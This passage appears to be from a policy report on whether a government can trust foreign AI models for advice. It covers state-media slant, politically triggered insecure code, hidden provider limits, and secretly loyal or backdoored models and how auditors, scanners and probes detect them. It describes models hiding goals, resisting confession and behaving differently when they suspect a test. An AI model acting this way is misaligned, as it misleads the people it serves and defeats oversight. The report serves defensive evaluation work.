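All these questions concern matters on which Beijing has an official line. The answers are therefore good evidence of the advice a ministry would get on a border with China, but little evidence of what it would get on a dispute between two Latin American states. There are some signs of slant on subjects further from China, though. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. StopFake, a site that tracks disinformation about Ukraine, reports that when DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, it referred vaguely to international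 concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

Counting false statements doesn't reveal what a model leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning text it produces before answering. The model rarely refused outright, but sensitive material in the reasoning was often missing from the answer, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or language that might mobilize people. This is the closest published finding to the selective framing that a ministry has to fear, because the official reads a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four Chinese models also avoided political requests in ways that an auditor counting only refusals would have missed. In Chinese, 23 percent of their answers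 to these requests were deflections, such as advice to go through official channels, compared with 2 percent in English.

CAISI is part of a government that wants other countries to buy American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A ministry in Brasília or Jakarta could apply the same reasoning to American AI.

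Other governments also can't count on CAISI for new figures. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released in May, is consistent with that complaint because it covers capability and cost but not narratives. The published scores don't clearly support the claim in Just Security's article that CAISI has found party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as slanted in Chinese as a DeepSeek model released months earlier, and its score in English was low.

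### American and European models

CAISI used American models only as a baseline for how often models repeat Chinese narratives. It did not measure how often they repeat Washington's, and no public test seems to have done so for American or European models on a similar scale. The choice of baseline models also matters, and MeriTalk points out that CAISI left out Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI.

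*InfoOps Bench* (2026) comes closer to treating models from different countries alike. It measured how often 19 models complied with requests built on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is in practice independent, and compared this with how often they complied with requests built on harmless political claims. For ten of the models, the difference was under 10 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China, 83 percent against 70 percent. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of two Chinese labs' low scores to political censorship. But testing whether an American model will criticize China is a poor way to find out how candid it is about the United States.

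In a crisis, a model's general tendency to favor escalation could matter more to the ministry than its bias for or against any one country, and that tendency need not depend on the developer's nationality. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested several models on more than 400 crisis scenarios in *Hawkish AI?* and found that DeepSeek's preference for escalation was similar to that of Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama.

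### How state media reaches a model's training data

A government can influence a model without any power over its developer. AI companies train models on text from the open web. State media is free and plentiful there, while many independent publishers now block the software that collects training text.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the process for China. They searched a public collection of Chinese training text for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or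 news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

They then tested whether such text changes a model by further training a small Llama model on different sets of Chinese documents and asking it political questions in Chinese. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. The original model answered plainly that China is an autocracy, whereas the version trained on scripted news denied it and cited the "people's democracy". The Llama model's earlier training included little Chinese text, so the same number of articles would probably change a large commercial model less.

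Commercial models show the pattern that the experiment would predict. According to the companion site by Waight and colleagues, nine human raters compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language were more favorable to the government where the press was less free. The models included OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, over which Beijing has no authority. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on 2026 models. All of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages.

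Waight and colleagues accept that each of these findings has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, with or without state scripts. But a finding about a different government supports the same conclusion. In an audit that StopFake summarizes, the group Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian repeated the Kremlin's line. A Chinese developer had no obvious reason to arrange that, and Russian-language training text easily explains it.

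Training data contains a large amount of state media, though it is a small share of the whole. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from a widely used training dataset. US outlets supplied the most English pages, 15.7 million, followed by Russian outlets with 8.3 million. Chinese outlets supplied 2.4 million. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 percent. Much of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters, such as public-service stations, blocking web crawlers, and state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages. The share is much larger in small languages, at 17.8 percent of the Uyghur text and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian, so a ministry that works in such a language faces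 a greater risk from training data than one that works in English.

Many AI systems fetch documents and base their answers on them. Li and colleagues also found that when such a system fetched a country's state media, its answers about territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English aimed at foreigners. The ministry's neighbor could therefore bias the advice about the border incident by publishing its version in English, even if the model were the ministry's own.

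Some developers filter their data to reduce the problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed material from Russian state-controlled sites and screened Russian-language text by topic. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated a Russian network's false stories in about a third of responses. Choosing which governments' words to remove is a political decision, and a state that uses a foreign model accepts the decisions its developer made.

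Slant from training data alone is less effective than the steering in the economic models, because it was fixed before the incident began and doesn't adjust to an official's threshold for acting. Chinese rules also require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so some of the slant in Chinese models is deliberate. But those rules are public, and nothing in the measurements suggests that anyone designed the slant to mislead a particular foreign ministry.

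### Software that gets worse for some users

The evidence that a model treats some users worse than others comes mostly from computer code, where testers can count the flaws. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests by the US security company CrowdStrike, which gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. In the model's standing instructions, CrowdStrike added phrases describing who wanted the code, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". It tried each of 121 variants five times on every task, for a total of 30,250 tests per model. The phrases had no bearing on the tasks, so they should have made no difference.

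Without them, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious security flaws. This rose to 27.2 percent when the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though 43 percent is closer. A request for payment software for a bank in Tibet produced a program with passwords written into the code and an unsafe way of reading customers' data. It came with a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". When the testers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur group, every version had severe vulnerabilities. One app looked complete but let anyone open the administrators' page. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

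CrowdStrike's results could be partly due to chance. Each variant had 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs. If those answers were independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large in one or two of 120 such comparisons. The political pattern is harder to explain by chance, because the company found significantly worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. An AI model graded the code. It agreed well with a human on 85 samples, but nobody has shown that the political phrases didn't affect its grading.

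DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Its reasoning often contained a full plan for the program, but the answer was then a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had run the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the behavior must come from training. It also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme. This is the study's most worrying result for a country that plans to build its national model from a foreign one, because it suggests that such tendencies can pass into a derived model along with the skills.

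The cause remains unknown. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training on one narrow subject worsens a model's behavior in others. A model that learned to associate "Falun Gong" with something bad might write worse code whenever the words appear. FDD, a Washington think tank, went further than CrowdStrike in the title of its *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The flawed payment program counts against deliberate sabotage, because it was not even valid code and a saboteur would want the victim to install it.

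Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) addresses a question closer to the ministry's, whether a model does worse work for a foreign government. The firm, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. It compared the security flaws in code they wrote for an unspecified user with those in code they wrote for a US government agency.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
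|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba, China) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (China) | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% |

Only the Qwen result is large, and it is hard to judge. Booz Allen's technical appendix reports 3,389 runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them because of refusals. Five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the user make 1,080 combinations, so on average there was less than one scored run for each. Booz Allen repeated some key tests up to 15 times, but it published no margins of error, and a difference of 5 percent may be due to chance. Refusals also distort the comparison, because if a model refuses the most sensitive requests, the programs left to score are not a fair sample of its work.

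The appendix has other weaknesses. In some experiments, the researchers used a longer description of an American user that included an instruction to write hardened code that meets defense standards, while the neutral description gave no security guidance. Safer code for the American would then reflect that instruction. The chart of changes appears to use a shorter phrase that avoids this problem. The researchers also write that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of each paired task and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". The firm's own chart contradicts this, showing average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 for Qwen, 32 for Kimi and 8 for DeepSeek.

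A model's nationality is a poor predictor of the quality of its code. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* noted that Kimi had the lowest overall flaw score of the five models, below the American one. Booz Allen says that it has no proof of intent, saw no backdoors and is describing a single experiment, but it still recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models it tested and invest in American ones. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology, and CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so both companies benefit when people are alarmed about these risks.

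The two studies also support each other less than they seem to. CrowdStrike tested phrases including "a government organization" and "based in the USA", but did not list either among those that made code worse. Its evidence concerns groups that Beijing represses. The claim that Chinese models write worse code for the US government rests on Booz Allen's test, and mainly on its results for one model.

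The harm to the ministry would be the same whether it came from sabotage or from a side effect of censorship, but the cause affects where to look. A side effect should appear around the subjects that the controller censors, which outsiders can list, while a saboteur would choose a condition that nobody would think of testing. Neither study shows a model giving worse diplomatic or military advice to a user it has identified as foreign. Such a difference would not be easy to see, because policy advice has no equivalent of a flaw count.

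### Changes made by the host

The clearest public example of a provider quietly weakening its model's answers is Anthropic's Fable 5, whose hidden limits led the company to apologize in June 2026. Anthropic had announced the limits deep in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safeguards at release. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage on June 10. Anthropic would reduce Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, such as requests to design the chips that train them, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The methods included rewriting the request before the model received it and altering the model's internal processing.

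Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average number of requests, the limits would affect at least 30 percent of their requests. The share would be smaller for heavy users. Limits on one ministry's questions about one border would affect a tiny share of total traffic, so nobody else would be likely to notice them.

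Researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the policy within a day of Willison's post, telling Wired that "we made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Requests that triggered the limits would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would see this each time. Anthropic said it had preferred hidden limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner. A hostile host would gain the same advantages from secrecy and would leave the announcement out of the system card.

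In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's posts before answering some contested political questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to describe this case when it mentions, without naming the product or the person, a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views. This doesn't show that Musk or anyone at xAI ordered the behavior, since a model with information about who built it might pick up the habit without being told to. Waight and colleagues mention another episode, in which xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic.

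Each of these changes left evidence that outsiders could see. Anthropic had written its policy down, Grok's searches were visible to users, and the chatbot kept bringing up the same subject. A host that made a ministry's answers slightly more cautious about one neighboring country would leave much less evidence.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor needs a trigger, which is the word, topic, user or situation that switches on the hidden behavior. In the border incident, the trigger might be the name of one disputed valley, and the model might respond to it by playing down reports of troops there. The model would give the ministry excellent advice until an official mentioned the valley.

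*AIs with Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. A secret loyalty differs from the requirement that Chinese models uphold socialist values, which any buyer can read, and from the side effect that CrowdStrike suspects, which would not be intended to benefit anyone.

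The two ideas overlap, and *AI Integrity* (2026) treats them as a range. At the simple end, a backdoor activates on an explicit trigger or crudely biases answers. At the far end, a model works toward its secret patron's goals across many situations, chooses its own means and changes its behavior to avoid detection, with no trigger for a tester to find. Such a model would be the real counterpart of the strategic adviser in economic theory, because it could estimate how much evidence the official wanted and supply just enough.

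*AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers have already trained simple, proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who examine only a model's answers miss them. Before adopting a model, the ministry would need to test for itself how often better tests catch such loyalties and whether retraining removes them.

The most extreme case, a model that schemes for someone else, is still conjecture. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to do this, but might gain them in the near future. Models have improved quickly since then, so that judgment should give little comfort to a ministry choosing a system to use for several years.

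Most discussion of these threats is about outsiders, who would have to slip poisoned text into the training data or bribe an employee. *AI Integrity* doubts that poisoned web text could instill a sophisticated loyalty, since that may require precise changes to the model's behavior, and it warns that companies may underestimate insiders who work on the later stages of training. A foreign power that controls the model would already have the access that an outsider would need to steal.

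### The House committees' report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation, begun in April, into where the models come from, how their developers train them and why American companies adopt them. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories among the investigation's sources.

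The report is most useful as evidence of how hard it is to know which model one is using. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes three companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. The report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, warns that others can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. A ministry that avoids every Chinese supplier could therefore still have Chinese-trained weights inside software from an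 American supplier.

Its fifth finding, which concerns steering more directly, is that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny, drawing on a reading of roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, describes the public support for this as outside research on insecure code written in response to politically sensitive prompts, and a government and industry assessment of the cyberattack skills of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The code research adds to the case for caution only as far as the original tests do, and a model's skill at hacking is no evidence that it gives biased advice. A classified annex may contain more evidence. The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models in federal systems, with a narrow waiver process, and testing them systematically.

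### Whether a state has misadvised another government this way

No public case shows a state using an AI model to give another government bad advice. The Estonian findings come closest. An intelligence service examined a foreign model and found distorted answers about its region. But the service was testing the model, and nothing suggests an Estonian official acted on those answers or that Beijing aimed them at Estonia. Waight and colleagues believe state media have so far influenced models only indirectly and unintentionally, though they warn that states now have more reason to do it deliberately.

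The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no advice has been steered. An official who received steered advice would see an ordinary recommendation that turned out badly, which also happens with honest advisers. A government that discovered the steering would have good reasons to keep quiet, such as the chance to study the controller's aims by asking the model more questions.

There is also reason to think that such cases have been rare or absent so far. Governments have only recently begun to use these models for serious work, and a controller gains nothing by steering advice that nobody follows. A company caught misleading one ministry would also lose the trust of its other foreign customers, and its government would lose whatever influence their dependence had brought. Fear of exposure would restrain a government least when the stakes are highest, because a state close to war may care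 more about influencing its neighbor's next decision than about an AI company's exports.

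## Testing the model before officials rely on it

There is no public case of steered advice, so a ministry has to look for steering in the model itself. Testers can compare its answers to nearly identical questions, search it for hidden objectives and backdoors, check where it came from, and retrain it. A small ministry should start with comparing answers, because that takes no special access.

### Changing one detail at a time

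In a matched-prompt test, testers ask a model the same question many times with one detail changed, and compare the answers. For the border incident, they would keep the case the same and change only the neighbor's name, using in turn the controller's own country, one of its allies, one of its rivals and a country in which it has no interest. If the model urges restraint mainly when the neighbor is the controller's ally, the ministry needs to find out why. Testers can also vary the user, by presenting the question as coming from a foreign ministry, a newspaper or a university.

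Some foreign-policy benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) work on this principle. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios, many with interchangeable countries, to produce 66,473 questions. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the neighbor's view that the treaty settled the matter or to rush troops into the disputed area. The country pairs include India and Pakistan, and the United States and Mexico, with each country taking both roles. All seven models tested showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the results.

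Two long answers always differ a little, so testers also need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing important has changed. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with pairs of prompts about breaches of international law that swapped the aggressor and target countries. An AI judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for uneven treatment in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The controls were invented countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma, an American model, to 2.1 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

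When the researchers reworded only the opening sentence, the answers still differed substantially. Swapping countries in conflict or tension increased the difference by a further 1.24 points, while swapping the control countries increased it by 0.57. A ministry that skipped the rewording test would mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias. One small OpenAI model scored 4.5 on the pairs in conflict or tension, among the worst results, but it also scored 3.75 on the control pairs.

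The developer's nationality is a poor guide to what such a test will find. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help in gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. In the pooled statistics, models were slightly more willing to help take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others, and both the American and Chinese models showed this tendency. However, the study counted only refusals, so it would not detect a model that steered a ministry through the answers it gave.

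The form of the question can also change the result. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models score two technical policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, each described as backed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. When the prompt asked only for a score out of 100, DeepSeek gave the American-backed policies 85.2 on average and the Chinese-backed ones 84.8. When the prompt also asked for a short justification, those scores fell to 74.8 and 61.5, while Google's Gemini raised its score for the Chinese-backed policies from 49.9 to 69.2. The experiment had only ten answers for each combination of policy and backer, but the shifts are large. A ministry should therefore test a model with the kind of prompt its officials will use and with a second form of that prompt.

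### How many answers a test needs

In the code tests by CrowdStrike, the share of seriously flawed programs rose from 19 to 27.2 percent, which is a realistic size for the kind of difference a ministry might look for. Suppose testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large (80 percent power), and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of answers needed for each version is roughly

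n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082², or about 410. A test with 250 answers per wording, as CrowdStrike had, would miss a real difference this large about four times in ten.

Testers would need about 1,550 answers per version if the real difference were half as large. If they instead compared 120 wordings with the default, as CrowdStrike did, they would need about 1,000 per version, because keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent requires a stricter standard for each comparison. The formula also assumes that answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to be similar, so asking 400 different questions gives better evidence than asking one question 400 times.

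Testers need many prompts to encounter a rare intervention. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one affected answer in n ordinary prompts is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 10,000 prompts. Those 10,000 prompts would produce three affected answers on average, and the tester would still have to recognize them, which is hard if the answers are only less helpful than they could have been.

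Ordinary prompts may also fail to reveal those limits, because the limits would fall mainly on a few organizations. An outside tester could send a million prompts about cooking and tax law without encountering one. A ministry would do better to send the questions its officials are likely to ask through both its own account and an account with no visible link to any government, then compare the answers.

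### Scoring advice

Testers can check a program for known security flaws, but often nobody can say what the right advice would have been, even afterwards. Jensen and colleagues accept that their benchmark has no "ground truth", and present it as a way to discover a model's preferences, not to grade them. A model may also have good reason to give different advice about different countries. Its advice about a nuclear-armed neighbor should differ from its advice about an unarmed one, and Chupilkin notes that the identity of a policy's backer can be relevant to whether the policy will work. Testing with invented countries avoids that problem, but the controller's slant probably wouldn't show up in those tests, because the controller has no interest in how an imaginary dispute ends.

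AI judges make large tests affordable but add errors of their own. CrowdStrike's judge matched a human's verdict on vulnerable code 91 percent of the time. If the true flaw rates were 19 and 27.2 percent, a judge that misclassified 9 percent of both flawed and sound answers would shrink the measured gap from 8.2 points to 6.7, and testers would need about 700 answers per version instead of 410. Judging political analysis is harder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Abboud and colleagues' two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.75 and with the main AI judge at 0.50. The judge did better on randomly chosen pairs, at 0.69. The researchers recommend using its scores to compare models and conditions, but warn against relying on its verdict about any single pair.

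A ministry can avoid some of this by recording what the model's answers contain instead of grading them. Before the test, its diplomats would list the options that competent advice on the border should include, such as the joint inspection that the treaty allows. Testers would then record how often each option appears, how many soldiers the model recommends and what probability it gives to an attack. Suppose the joint inspection appears in 60 percent of answers when the neighbor is a neutral country and in 50 percent when it is the controller's ally. About 385 answers per version would be enough to detect that difference. Testers can find omissions this way because they have time to think of the missing options, while an official in a crisis may not.

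The test can find only differences between versions that somebody thought to compare. A model that pushed every user toward escalation would pass, because its answers wouldn't differ between users. A model with a backdoor triggered by the name of a particular valley together with a report of troop movements would also pass if no tester put both in the same prompt.

### Searching for hidden objectives

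To find a hidden objective that has no trigger, auditors must work out what the model is trying to achieve. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to uncover it. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only ask the model questions failed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* likewise finds that such audits have missed planted loyalties. A ministry using a hosted model, like the team that failed, can only ask it questions. A ministry that downloads the weights is better off but usually still lacks the training data.

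For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. With the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied passages for the model being tested to continue, it succeeded 58 percent of the time. Tools that inspected a model's internal workings helped less, and only with some models.

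Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the models. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. It helped little or not at all with models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confessing. A controller hiding a loyalty would have no reason to choose the version that is easiest to audit.

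These rates also overstate how well an auditor would do in practice, because the researchers knew the answer and could pick out the one correct guess. A ministry would receive ten guesses and have to decide which, if any, to believe.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, holds that audits of a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this could change as models get better at keeping secrets. That may be right for a loyalty that influences everything a model does, but it is less plausible for one that affects only advice about a single border. Forethought also considers loyalties activated by a password very hard for audits to catch.

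The ministry can test its own auditors. It can train a harmless hidden preference into a copy of an open-weight model, give the auditors that copy and an untouched one, and measure how often they correctly tell which is which. The result applies only to hidden behavior of the kind the ministry planted, but a team that cannot find that kind should not certify a foreign model.

### Scanning for backdoors

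A scanner tries to find a backdoor's trigger without knowing what it is. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of training text, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. On backdoors that insert insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

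Suppose a ministry puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent before the scan. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors, a clean scan would lower that to about 1.3 percent. But this holds only if the controller used the kind of backdoor Microsoft tested the scanner on. The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. If it could not detect the kind the controller used at all, the chance would still be 10 percent after a clean scan.

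Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what a defender can find with the weights but no training data, no clean model for comparison and no certainty that anything is wrong. They built about 800 backdoored models. Searches that used the model's own mathematics to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the real trigger. A plain lookup inserted about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and recorded which candidates produced the unwanted behavior. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

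However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. The lookup therefore shows that testers can recognize a trigger once they try it, but not that they would think to try it. Even the single-word search requires 3.6 million answers per model, and a search for two-word triggers would be far larger, since 24,000 words make 576 million ordered pairs. The defender also has to know what behavior to look for. A ministry could search for answers that play down troop movements and miss a backdoor that exaggerates them.

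Some of the backdoors were activated by a subject rather than a trigger word. A question about Tesla's factories, for example, drew a passage on the owner's "erratic management style". A ministry would fear something similar when asking about a disputed valley. For such backdoors, matched prompts are a practical alternative to scanning, since the ministry knows which valleys, treaties and neighbors matter to it and can test each one.

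Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably detects every backdoor. They add that a model is suspicious if it is unusually easy to jailbreak, because poisoning often made their models that way.

The newest approach examines a model's weights without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation that produces a top candidate for one word or fragment of the trigger phrase. The candidate was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors and for 22 of 26 where the attacker had taken steps that might defeat the method. These results are impressive, but the two models tested were very small. The full DeepSeek-R1 is more than 1,800 times larger than either, and Khilar describes a remaining failure without offering a fix. The tests also covered only backdoors added by fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model), whereas a controller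 can add one at any stage.

A scan is still worth running on any model whose weights the ministry holds. If it finds a working trigger, the ministry can reject the model immediately, but a clean result should change the ministry's plans much less.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, between receiving a question and giving an answer. These may contain information that the answer leaves out. The simplest way to use them is with a probe, a formula trained to distinguish the activations of normal behavior from those of bad behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored a backdoored model's bad behavior higher than its normal behavior more than 99 percent of the time, even when the probes were trained without the trigger. It warns that a different family of models, or a backdoor trained against a known probe,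 might not produce the same signal.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, which pushes the descriptions to be informative. Anthropic tested the method on a model with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without seeing the training data, auditors who used the method identified the motivation only 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors using other tools.

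The descriptions can be wrong. Some mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training. Testers can catch those errors by checking the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a description may reflect the processing of the copy that wrote it rather than that of the model being tested. Anthropic itself looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. A ministry should not reject a model or accuse a government because of one alarming sentence.

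The method's descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected a test 16 percent of the time in a check for destructive actions during programming, although it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 percent in real conversations. This affects every other test, because a model that can tell a test from real work could behave well only in the test, whether or not anyone trained it to. Testers should therefore make their questions look like the ministry's ordinary work, with real past cases and the usual formatting and spelling mistakes.

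### Where the model and its training data came from

Provenance checks examine a model's history instead of its behavior. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. These would show where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it, which model generated any artificial data, and who approved each release. The report also recommends comparing the running model's hash with a reference hash. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them.

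A ministry that downloads a model can check its fingerprint in minutes to find out whether it received the same file as everyone else. This is useful because a controller that wanted to deceive one ministry without risking its other customers might well send it a special version. A matching fingerprint does not show that the published model gives honest advice.

Auditing the training data is much harder. The report considers a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. In earlier experiments, 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an attacker would need to insert 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through, which is only 0.00029 percent of the total. The calculation assumes that the filter never discards good text by mistake, which real filters do.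 It also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for the larger model, although the experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters.

*AI Integrity* is mainly about protecting an honest developer from spies, criminals and disloyal staff. A ministry that distrusts the developer, or the government behind it, cannot rely on the same records, because the developer keeps them. The ministry also cannot easily repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model, because training involves chance and two honest runs can produce different weights. *AI Integrity* calls for research into training runs that outsiders could replicate. Until such runs are possible, good records are evidence against tampering by third parties, and they give investigators something to check if a whistleblower comes forward. A developer's refusal to say what went into a model is weak evidence of dishonesty,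 since many honest companies refuse for commercial reasons.

### Whether retraining removes the problem

A ministry that cannot rule out steering might try to train it away, and an encouraging result came in July 2026. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

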